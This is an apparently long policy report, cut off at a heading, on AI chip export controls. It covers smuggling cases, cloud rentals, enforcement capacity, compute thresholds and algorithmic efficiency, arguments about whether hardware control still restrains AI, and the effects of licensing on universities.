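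The New York Times reported a less orderly handover, as summarised in Stanciuc (2026), *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*. It said Nvidia's general counsel emailed the investigators in August 2025, saying a senior Commerce official had permitted the contact. The investigators declined a meeting, and the official told them to follow the rules in handling the case. Some officials still worried that the contact could taint the case. The Justice Department then asked Commerce to pause its work. The Times relied largely on unnamed officials, and the order of events doesn't prove that the email caused the pause.

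BIS did not need to wait for a criminal case to put Megaspeed on the Entity List or to send Nvidia a letter requiring a licence for sales to Megaspeed. Gioino reports that, according to Nvidia, BIS did neither and Nvidia blocked Megaspeed voluntarily. Senator Tim Scott has asked Commerce to preserve its records on Megaspeed and to list every such letter since January 2025. Those records should show whether officials lacked evidence or had it and did not act.

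Singapore asked the United States for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He believed the diversion happened further down the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers and those makers had supplied data centres and cloud companies. Nvidia maintains that it complied with export law. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

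Huang's testimony matters because he had previously played smuggling down, though he gave no total that would help measure it. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks asked the Commerce Secretary to investigate whether his earlier remarks had misled officials and influenced their decision to license Nvidia's chips for China, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026). Since the hearing, both sides agree that smuggling occurs, but they still disagree about how much Nvidia knew and whether it looked hard enough.

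### Renting chips abroad before November 2026

Estimates of smuggling leave out Chinese companies that use chips abroad instead of bringing them into China. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, planning to train AI models in data centres there and take the finished models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). The Malaysian government said it was checking the report. That month the United States was asking Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, but monitoring shipments doesn't detect rentals.

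Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing power Chinese customers rent through the cloud, but the market was large enough to make it important. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 were available to rent commercially. If Chinese customers had rented just 7 per cent of that capacity, it would have roughly matched the median estimate of how much computing power was smuggled. The 9 million is the most they could have rented, and most of it certainly went to other customers.

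Whether these earlier rentals were legal or a form of evasion has been in dispute since BIS issued its November 2026 rule. In April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted if neither the customer nor the intended use was prohibited, which matched BIS's position since 2009.

If the rentals were lawful, the rules have a gap, and BIS can't be blamed for not punishing the companies. If some were unlawful, BIS let companies break the law openly for years, and its enforcement record is worse than it looks from the smuggling figures.

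### The agency's capacity

BIS has few resources for policing a trade of this size. Its budget for fiscal year 2025 was about $191 million, which had to cover controls on every kind of sensitive technology. The Super Micro scheme alone allegedly involved thirteen times as much money. That year, one BIS export control officer was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region that most known smuggling routes pass through.

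More visits would help only if officers could trust what they saw, because an inspection that counts boxes can make a smuggler's paperwork look more credible. In December 2025 a Commerce Department officer inspected servers that a buyer was supposedly storing. Prosecutors allege that the real machines had already gone to China, that Sun had helped replace them with dummies, and that he lied to the officer. Super Micro's compliance staff had recorded 2,107 servers in an earlier count, which prosecutors say the conspirators also staged.

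The agency has also struggled to process licence applications. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands were stuck and that an American official had called the backlog the longest in over thirty years. These delays affect only exporters who follow the law, because smugglers don't apply. The November 2026 rule will bring in more applications, and unless BIS gets more staff, officials may have to take time away from investigations to process them.

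#### The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act

In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for information about chip smuggling. They would receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines that their information led to (Sen. Mark Warner's office, 2026, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). The act would require BIS to set up a secure platform for reports, keep whistleblowers' identities confidential and protect them from retaliation. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of receiving a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. Known terrorists and criminals could not claim a reward, nor could federal employees who found the information through their work.

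The whistleblower reward scheme copies one at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. It suits chip smuggling because large smuggling operations need many people, such as sales staff, warehouse workers and freight agents, and a reward might tempt any of them to come forward. On a fine of $100 million, a whistleblower could collect $10 million to $30 million. Warner's office cites reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions of over $100 million each.

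But the reward depends on the government collecting a fine. Someone who reports a shell company in Malaysia may get nothing if the company has no assets the United States can reach. Informants therefore have the strongest incentive to report large American firms, which can pay. The bill also provides no new money. Fines would fund the rewards and run the programme, while BIS would have to meet the 60-day deadline with its existing investigators. The bill still needed House approval when it left the Senate.

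### Does the leakage show that control has failed?

Critics can argue that the licensing system has fallen short of its own goal of keeping advanced chips from China. Smuggling may have supplied a third of China's computing power, and one of Nvidia's largest customers in Southeast Asia bought billions of dollars' worth of chips before anyone stopped it. Prosecutors allege that the Super Micro group was diverting B200s by April 2025, when they were still new, and the Financial Times found that the B200 had become the most widely available chip on China's black market. Huang argues that the restrictions hurt American companies without slowing Chinese AI, according to The Next Web, though Nvidia would profit from looser rules.

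Supporters reply that the controls were never going to stop every chip, and that they succeed if they leave China with fewer chips at higher prices. There is good evidence that they have done this to some extent. According to Epoch AI, resale prices in China can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At those markups, a buyer would pay an extra $170 million to $340 million for 10,000 H100s, which cost $340 million at the launch price. Smuggled chips also often come in small lots. Some dealers reported orders of 200 or 300 chips, which are useful for research but far too few to train a leading model quickly.

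Licensing also appears to have reduced the computing power that Chinese companies got from legal purchases. They spent $18 billion on H20s, which gave them the equivalent of 220,000 H100s. At the H100's launch price, the same money would have bought about 530,000 H100s. This comparison somewhat overstates the loss, because the H20 has fast memory and runs finished models better than its speed rating suggests. The loss still appears large, and it did not depend on catching smugglers.

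Because China makes few AI chips itself, smuggling adds considerably to its supply but has very little effect on the American lead in hardware. Both sides can find support in this. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, compared with American production of 6.89 million, the Hudson Institute reports. A B300 is worth roughly 2.3 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the chips smuggled in 2025 alone equal about 210,000 B300s. That is more than the top of the range for Huawei's 2026 output and about 3 per cent of American output that year.

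On this evidence, licensing has restricted China's supply, but enforcement against smuggling has been poor. Much of the restriction comes from large companies such as Nvidia declining to break the law openly, and comparatively little from catching violators. This matters for extending licensing, because a scheme meant to deny China most advanced chips can tolerate an amount of smuggling that would ruin a treaty with a limit of 16 chips.

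A measured rate of diversion would be the most useful new figure and could settle more of the dispute. If inspectors chose 1,000 exported chips at random and their owners could not produce 50 of them, the true share of missing chips would probably be between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. Investigators would still have to find out how many of the missing chips had gone to China, but the estimate would no longer depend on detection rates for tax evasion.

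The black-market premium is another good indicator, particularly if someone recorded it every month for the same chip. A rise after a crackdown would suggest that smugglers were finding chips harder to get. A fall towards zero would suggest that the controls no longer restricted supply, unless demand for the smuggled chip had collapsed, for instance because BIS had licensed a comparable one. The time between a chip's launch and its arrival in China in large quantities would show how long the controls delay access.

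The seriousness of smuggling also depends on who ends up with the chips. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are spread over thousands of small owners, they are of limited use for training the largest models, but it would be a much more serious failure if a few companies have gathered them into clusters of 10,000 or more. These figures could also mislead without a count of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, since a fall in smuggling might only mean that they had switched to renting. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs a know-your-customer scheme or something similar to learn how companies get around its existing rules.

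## Does controlling hardware still control what AI can do?

If export rules were perfectly enforced, governments would control who has AI chips, but they would control what AI can do only to the extent that its abilities depend on having many chips. Developers need less compute each year to train a model of a given ability. But the companies with the most chips still build the best models, and Chinese developers who are losing access to American chips expect to fall behind schedule.

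### How fast training gets cheaper

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress and measure it by how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls. The gains come from better model designs, training procedures and data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives an early estimate for image recognition: the FLOP needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier, fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled about every 16 months.

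Estimates for today's general-purpose models are higher and less certain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first had to find a lasting measure of ability, because most tests become too easy for new models within a few years. They combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale. They then assumed that a model's ability *C* depends on its training compute *F* as follows:

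*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* is the benefit of extra compute and *b* is the quality of the training method. To find *k*, they compared models within three families of Meta's Llama, because Meta used the same method and data throughout each family. The average was 0.168. Among leading models *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell each year by a factor of

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

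The estimate of *k* is the weak point. The three Llama families give annual efficiency gains of about 5, 4 and 20 times, and statistical error widens the range to between 1 and 50 times. Ho and colleagues distrusted the family that produced the 20-times figure but had no strong reason to exclude it. They also assumed that efficiency improves equally fast for small and large training runs, but had too little data to test this.

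The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, from a 2024 study. Barnett (2026), in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of 3 to 60 times from earlier work and makes no new measurement.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. The number of years until it takes only 10²⁴ FLOP is log 100 divided by the log of the annual efficiency gain. The last column of the table gives the time until a single RTX 5090 gaming card could do the same training in a year at 40 per cent utilisation, ignoring the card's small memory.

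| Annual efficiency gain | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP is enough | Years until one gaming card is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 14.2 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 9.0 |
| 6× | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 2.4 |

Limits on cluster size also become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would leave unregistered, need about 1,800 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer who starts a year later could get the same result on the same chips in 300 days, and one who starts two years later could get it in 50 days. Governments therefore have to lower the cap on training over time or, as the treaty would, slow the research that makes training more efficient.

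#### Smaller gains for smaller clusters

The table probably exaggerates how soon small clusters will matter. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. They estimated from other studies that the improvements they hadn't tested contributed another factor of less than ten, so they could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

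Most of the remaining gain came from changes that help more as training runs get larger. The main one was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a more demanding level. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than those with little.

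*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses invented numbers to illustrate how an algorithm can save a larger share of compute in larger runs. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each input, might save about 10 per cent of the compute in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but three-quarters of it in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) also found slower progress at small scale. They trained models with each year's published methods and datasets, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times more efficient and better models made it another 3.7 times more efficient, for a combined gain of 44 times, or about 1.9 times a year. Most of this gain came from public datasets, so anyone who can download them can benefit from it.

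These experiments used far less computing power than the runs that regulators worry about. Even 10²⁴ FLOP is 100,000 times larger than Patel and Han's biggest run, and Gundlach and colleagues' largest model had only 29 million parameters. The evidence for slow progress is therefore good at the scale of hobbyists' machines but weak at the scale of thousand-chip clusters, which can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

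Progress may also have sped up since these studies' data were collected. In November 2026 OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. METR, which evaluates AI models, estimates that this loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Gains on measures of what the models can do did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why.

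### Leading models below the legal thresholds

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP of compute (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). A pseudonymous forum user points out that this figure includes the later stages of training (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*).

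California and New York both use 10²⁶ FLOP to define the models their new laws cover, which appears to exclude many of these Claude models. When Anthropic endorsed the Californian law in September 2025, it called the figure "an acceptable starting point" but warned that it could miss some powerful models. *Beyond FLOPs*, by the lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, recounts this and adds that California's Department of Technology must review the definition by 1 January 2027.

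Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, had already objected to fixed thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, and she pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones released shortly before. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining compute with other measures of risk. At the time, no developer had announced a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, so her criticism of that figure was mostly a prediction. Kaplan's disclosure is strong evidence that she was right about fixed thresholds.

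It is weaker evidence against controlling hardware. In a reply to backslashN, another user notes that "most" does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Models below that figure can also be far beyond a small developer's means. A training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would occupy 10,000 H100s for almost five months, so a register of large clusters would still show who had the hardware for it. Legislators could lower the threshold to 10²⁵, the figure the European Union uses, but they would need to keep lowering it and would cover more developers each time.

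### What a limit on training misses

Barnett says that training a frontier model typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest openly published models take up about a terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 could hold such a model, and an owner of 16 would not have to register under the treaty. That owner could serve only a few users at a time. A limit on clusters might therefore prevent someone from training a dangerous model but could not prevent people from using one that a developer had already released.

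Developers can also get more out of a model by letting it work longer. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better when it can use more compute on a task. This extra compute doesn't count towards a training threshold. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes between models that benefit from more compute only up to the amount they used per task in training and newer ones that keep improving beyond it. The newer kind is harder to test for safety, because someone who uses a hundred times as much compute on a task as the tester did may discover abilities that the tester missed.

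Developers teach models to reason mainly through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful attempts at tasks. It can make models much more capable. Using Kaplan's data, Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149. These comparisons are rough because the tests did not all use the same settings. A threshold that counts all training compute would include reinforcement learning, but a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns could create new safety risks.

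Developers still need hardware when their models reason at run time. If a dangerous task took many copies of a model several weeks, it would require a large cluster, and officials could watch clusters of that size. But they would have to monitor how people use models as well as how developers train them, which would be much more intrusive because the same data centres answer millions of ordinary requests.

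Distillation also saves compute. A developer trains a model on answers from a more capable one and gets much of that model's ability for a fraction of the original cost. Yu (2026) reports in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk* that the Chinese start-up Moonshot was accused in July 2026 of improperly extracting capabilities from American models while developing its Kimi K3. Chip licensing cannot stop this, since the developer needs only access to the other model's answers. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that New York's law does cover models distilled from those above its threshold.

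The companies that own the original models can do more to prevent distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced safeguards against it, and these have slowed Chinese developers, according to anonymous sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Distillation also requires a stronger model to learn from, so if licensing kept every developer from training a particular dangerous model, nobody could distil it.

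### Why the largest owners of chips stay ahead

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argue in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that greater efficiency also helps the companies with the most chips. They describe an access effect, in which more developers can train a model of a given ability, and a performance effect, in which everyone can train a better model on the hardware they already have.

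If a company has 100 times as many chips as its rival and training becomes six times more efficient each year, the rival could match the company's present model in 2.6 years. By then, the company could use the same efficiency gains to train a model that would require 100 times its present compute with today's methods, so it would still be ahead. Hardware controls can therefore preserve a lead for much longer than they can keep a particular ability out of reach. This limit matters less for American export controls on China, which mainly aim to preserve a lead, than for a treaty against superintelligence, which works only if nobody builds it.

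Chips matter for research too, because developers find better training methods by running experiments. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities, but also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure fits that description, rising from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You's analysis for Epoch AI.

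A single training run at the legal threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about half a per cent of what Anthropic now spends in a year. In late November 2026, an hour on one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.19, according to an index cited by The Business Times. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take about 30 million chip-hours and cost roughly $220 million. Much of the rest of Anthropic's spending goes on serving customers and running experiments.

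How much would research slow down if a government restricted chips? Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If research labour stayed the same, halving research compute would slow progress to 73 per cent of its former rate, and cutting compute by 90 per cent would slow it to 35 per cent. Tadepalli concludes that governments should consider rules on research compute. But in this model labour can partly replace chips, and AI can do some of the labour. If AI multiplied research labour by ten, progress would continue at its former rate even after a 94 per cent cut in compute. The model's exponents are assumptions, so these figures illustrate the trade-off but don't predict its size.

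Freezing the size of training runs would also have a limited effect on its own. Ho and colleagues' central estimates are that the ability of leading models was rising by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would have added about 0.3. Without any increase in training compute, ability would therefore still have grown at a little over half the actual rate. Growth would probably have slowed further later, since some methods help only in larger runs.

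### What the controls do to Chinese developers

Reports from China are the most direct evidence that chip shortages still slow developers. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months but expects to take a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' sources. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report that Nvidia chips in other countries were decisive in developing Kimi K3. If Moonshot loses that access, K3's successor might not appear until mid-2027.

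Moonshot was short of hardware even before the American government restricted these rentals in November 2026. Shen (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to Kimi K3 in July because demand had outgrown its computing capacity. A company in that position has to choose between serving customers and training its next model.

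Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One source told reporters that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later, but that American safeguards against distillation were also partly to blame for the delay.

These accounts come from anonymous insiders, and a company that misses a deadline has a reason to blame Washington. Moonshot's forecast also assumes a complete loss of access, whereas the November rule still allows smaller rentals without a licence. The rental market offers some independent support. The hourly rental price of a B300 fell by 7 per cent between the end of October and late November, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. But a price change over one month could have other causes.

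Chinese developers have responded to the shortage by using computing power more efficiently. According to Yu, Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American systems even though the company had comparatively little compute. If allegations that Moonshot distilled other models and had access to export-controlled Nvidia hardware are true, they would explain part of that success. In November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters.

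#### Chinese chip production

Chinese factories are a long way from replacing American chips. The Institute for Progress forecasts that Huawei's output in 2026 will equal between 0.9 and 2.3 per cent of expected American production. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounted for roughly 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, which suggests a higher output, though the two organisations may count chips differently.

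Even the lower forecast, equivalent to between 140,000 and 370,000 H100s, is large compared with the thresholds in law. If Huawei's customers put a whole year's production into one efficient cluster, they could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 8 to 20 days. They will not do that, because many companies share the chips and use most of them for other work. But a tenth of the production would be enough for such a run in under seven months. A determined Chinese government could therefore train a model at today's legal thresholds, even though export controls can keep China well behind the United States in total computing power.

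### Does the option to restrain AI shrink over time?

Barnett uses these trends to argue that governments are losing the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decide that they must. A plan like Scher and colleagues' treaty, which Barnett has in mind, could fail if governments lose track of the hardware, the cap stops preventing dangerous models, someone trains such a model anyway, or restraint becomes politically impossible. Governments could reverse some of these changes, for example by repairing a monitoring system that someone had learned to fool, but Barnett considers it almost impossible to reverse algorithmic progress or the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

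The number of AI chips held outside the five largest owners has grown, but those five also increased their share of the world's AI compute in 2024 and 2025. Everyone else still had about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, far more than a developer needs to reach the treaty's cap. Barnett also distinguishes between growth in numbers and growth in share, and expects new chips to be easier to track than those already sold.

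There is good evidence that training caps lose their effect as efficiency improves. How fast this happens is much less certain. In Barnett's extreme case, one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, but this holds only if small machines benefit from efficiency gains as much as large ones. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, which would make it easier to stay below a limit on the size of each cluster.

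Barnett's best-supported claim is that a trained model is harder to control than one that hasn't been trained yet. Developers routinely make many copies of a model's weights during training, and nobody can reliably prove that they have deleted every copy. A government that learned of a model only after it was trained could shut down the cluster used to train it, but could not assure a rival that the model was gone.

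Barnett's exemption for existing models is harder to defend. The treaty would let people keep using them on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous, but Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help develop dangerous ones. METR estimates that AI caused 80 per cent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research, while Tadepalli puts the share at less than half. If current models already speed up research that much, they may meet the definition, in which case governments would have to monitor their use as well as new training.

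Barnett also warns that nobody will recognise the point of no return in advance. The Claude disclosure is a small example. Outside estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, according to Kaplan, but outsiders learned this only after the models were on sale. Barnett therefore recommends that governments start early by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring tools and requiring developers to report what their models can do. Barnett expects these measures to be relatively cheap but does not estimate their cost.

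Hardware control could be obsolete before it is ready. Onni Aarne and colleagues estimate that secure hardware locks begun now would become widespread in mid-2032 at the earliest. If the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of six each year, one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 5 × 10²¹ by then, roughly a year's work for one gaming card, and the locks would be nearly useless against it. If the factor is three, that capability would still take 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than a year's work for 16 H100s, and the locks would still be worth having. Registers and cloud records have an advantage because governments could introduce them years earlier.

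## What would licensing mean for universities and small research groups?

Academic AI researchers typically use fewer than ten chips at a time, so most schemes aimed at frontier developers would not affect them. But the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' treaty would, and some export rules apply even to a single chip.

### What academics have to work with

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions. A typical respondent could use four chips for a few days per experiment, and some of the better equipped had 8 to 16. Only 10 per cent had access to H100s. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's cluster at 3 out of 5 or lower, and 41 per cent could not run a job across several machines. Most used their chips to adapt existing models, run them or train small ones. The percentages are rough because the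 sample was small and recruited through social media and word of mouth.

Newer figures come from *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026), which extracted chip counts from papers at three leading conferences on language processing. About half of the 2025 papers gave no usable count. Among the rest, 36 per cent used one or two chips, 52 per cent used three to eight, and 12 per cent used more than eight. The median paper's hardware was as fast as four A100s, or about one and a quarter H100s, the next generation. Papers with authors from industry reported more hardware, so the academic median is probably lower.

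Universities also run shared clusters, and a few are large:

- Stanford's Marlowe has 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*. That is 1.3 chips per group. A new group starts with 5,000 free chip-hours, enough to run eight chips for 26 days.
- Harvard's Kempner Institute announced an expansion to 1,144 chips in March 2026, including 384 H100s and 424 of the newer H200s (John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*). The institute's director says that very few universities can match it.
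- CENIC AIR pools 1,044 chips at more than 20 Californian campuses, which own their own machines, as SDSC (2026), the San Diego Supercomputer Center, explains.
- Australian research institutions average 355 chips per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three people, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). Users in every field share them.

Universities are falling further behind companies in computing capacity. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that university capacity is growing by about 18 per cent a year and industry capacity by 78 per cent. At those rates, the ratio of industry capacity to university capacity would increase almost eightfold in five years.

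#### Public computing in 2026

The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing power from government, universities and companies. Its pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years (Allen and Taufer, *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, 2026). In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million over five years for a centre to run a permanent version. The centre will coordinate providers, build a single portal and support users (UC San Diego, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, 2026). That sum would buy about 1,000 H100s at their launch price, but the award is for running the service. NSF has also announced regional hubs, in partnership with state and local governments, to give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing power.

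California plans to build a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not yet done so. SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier models, created a 14-member consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably be within the University of California. The consortium must send the legislature a framework by 1 January 2027 and will then dissolve, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. On 1 December 2026 the consortium was still preparing its assessment of the state's computing resources, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources* (2026). The State of California's official listing, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, shows no report filed.

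The CalCompute section takes effect only once legislators appropriate money for it. California Compute's *Primary Documents*, an undated page from a coalition that campaigns for the cluster, says they had not done so. The consortium's recent work may mean that they have since appropriated some money, but a report costs far less than a cluster, so the money may not cover the cluster itself.

### A department with 64 H100s

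Suppose a computer science department owns eight servers with eight H100s each. At the launch price, the chips cost about $2.2 million. A researcher who adapts or runs an existing model typically needs four to eight H100s, according to *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of an NSF workshop. The cluster could therefore serve 8 to 16 such people at once. Its total processing performance (TPP) is

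64 × 15,832 ≈ 1.01 million,

and at 40 per cent utilisation it would take about 450 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Regime | Trigger | Where the department stands | What it would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | About 1/1,600 of the trigger | Nothing |
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 act | Final training run of 10²⁴ FLOP | 15 months of non-stop training | Probably not register a training plan, but the government might track its chips |
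| Center for AI Policy's 2025 act | $1 billion spent on training | Chips cost $2.2 million | Seek no deployment permit; meet security standards if the regulator counted it as a major cluster |
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Four times the limit | Register and accept verification |
| BIS rule of November 2026 | 12 million TPP for companies from China and certain other countries | About a twelfth of the trigger | Nothing in the United States; elsewhere it depends on the country |

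The 2024 act would also have required a permit to possess the weights of a "high-concern" model, so a group in the department that downloaded one to study its safety might have needed a permit, even though it could never have trained the model itself. Harvard would have been closer to the training trigger, since 400 of its H200s could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about ten weeks.

Under the treaty, the department would have to list its chips, let inspectors check them and report any that it sold or scrapped. Barnett's plan for restraining AI, which follows the treaty, could be much more burdensome. It would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, so the department might keep the right to use its chips but lose its machine room.

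The effect of the November 2026 rule depends on where the department is. A department in Tokyo could lend all 64 chips to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold. An exporter would need a licence to sell any of the chips to a department in São Paulo, because the requirement for Brazil and the four other newly controlled countries has no published minimum quantity. An American university's campus in Singapore might avoid the licence that a Singaporean university needs, because of the exemption for buyers with an American parent.

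A university department in Shanghai that wants to buy an H100 also needs its supplier to get a licence. The chip is slow enough to qualify for the case-by-case review that BIS introduced in January 2026, but the supplier would have to meet the same long list of conditions as for a large commercial sale.

### Rules that apply below any threshold

An American university can export controlled technology without sending anything abroad, because US law treats releasing it to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. This is known as a deemed export, and the rule could affect many graduate students. Brookings' *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (2024) cites 2021 figures in which foreign nationals made up 74 per cent of full-time graduate students in electrical engineering and 72 per cent in computer and information sciences.

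In export law, "technology" means the information someone needs to develop, make or use a product. A Chinese student who runs a program on the department's H100s doesn't normally learn how to make them, so using the chips is not normally a deemed export. That could change if a chipmaker shared confidential design files with the student's research group, or if the government controlled AI models as well as chips, since students work directly with a model's weights and code.

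#### The fundamental research exclusion

Universities rely heavily on an exemption for "fundamental research". The Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics if the researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. A professor who plans to publish a training method and has accepted no such restrictions can therefore discuss it with a Chinese doctoral student before publication.

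The exclusion does not cover hardware. The department would need a licence to ship one of its servers to a partner in Beijing, even if the two groups planned to publish their work openly. The exclusion also does not cover controlled information that the researchers received from somebody else, such as a company's confidential chip design. If a sponsor has the right to block publication, the whole project can lose the exclusion.

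The exemption also applies only to export law. If Congress created a register of chips or a permit for training runs, universities would need a separate exemption for research in that law.

#### Joint work and remote users

Universities can share published results with anyone, but joint projects usually involve more than that. An American university that works with a Chinese one has to check whether its partner is on the Entity List, which includes Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. If it is, sending the partner equipment or unpublished software that the research exclusion doesn't cover can require a licence, even for items that other Chinese universities could receive without one.

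The rules treat letting a partner log in to a cluster differently from sending it chips. BIS's November rule applies to overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing power to companies, so it doesn't affect most academic collaborations. A 2023 House bill, the Closing Loopholes for the Overseas Use and Development of Artificial Intelligence Act, would have been much stricter. According to Brookings, it would have required the Commerce Department to prohibit Americans from supporting remote use of any listed AI chip by an entity in China or Macau. The bill set no minimum quantity, so providing access to a single H100 could have been illegal.

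Identity checks would affect universities as customers and possibly as providers. A researcher who rents chips in the cloud could fairly easily answer a few questions about identity and funding. The operators of a shared cluster such as CENIC AIR would have more work if the law counted them as cloud providers, because they would have to verify users at many campuses. Under the Romney bill, a Chinese student would not have needed a check while in California, but might have needed one to log in from China during the summer.

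#### Who does the paperwork

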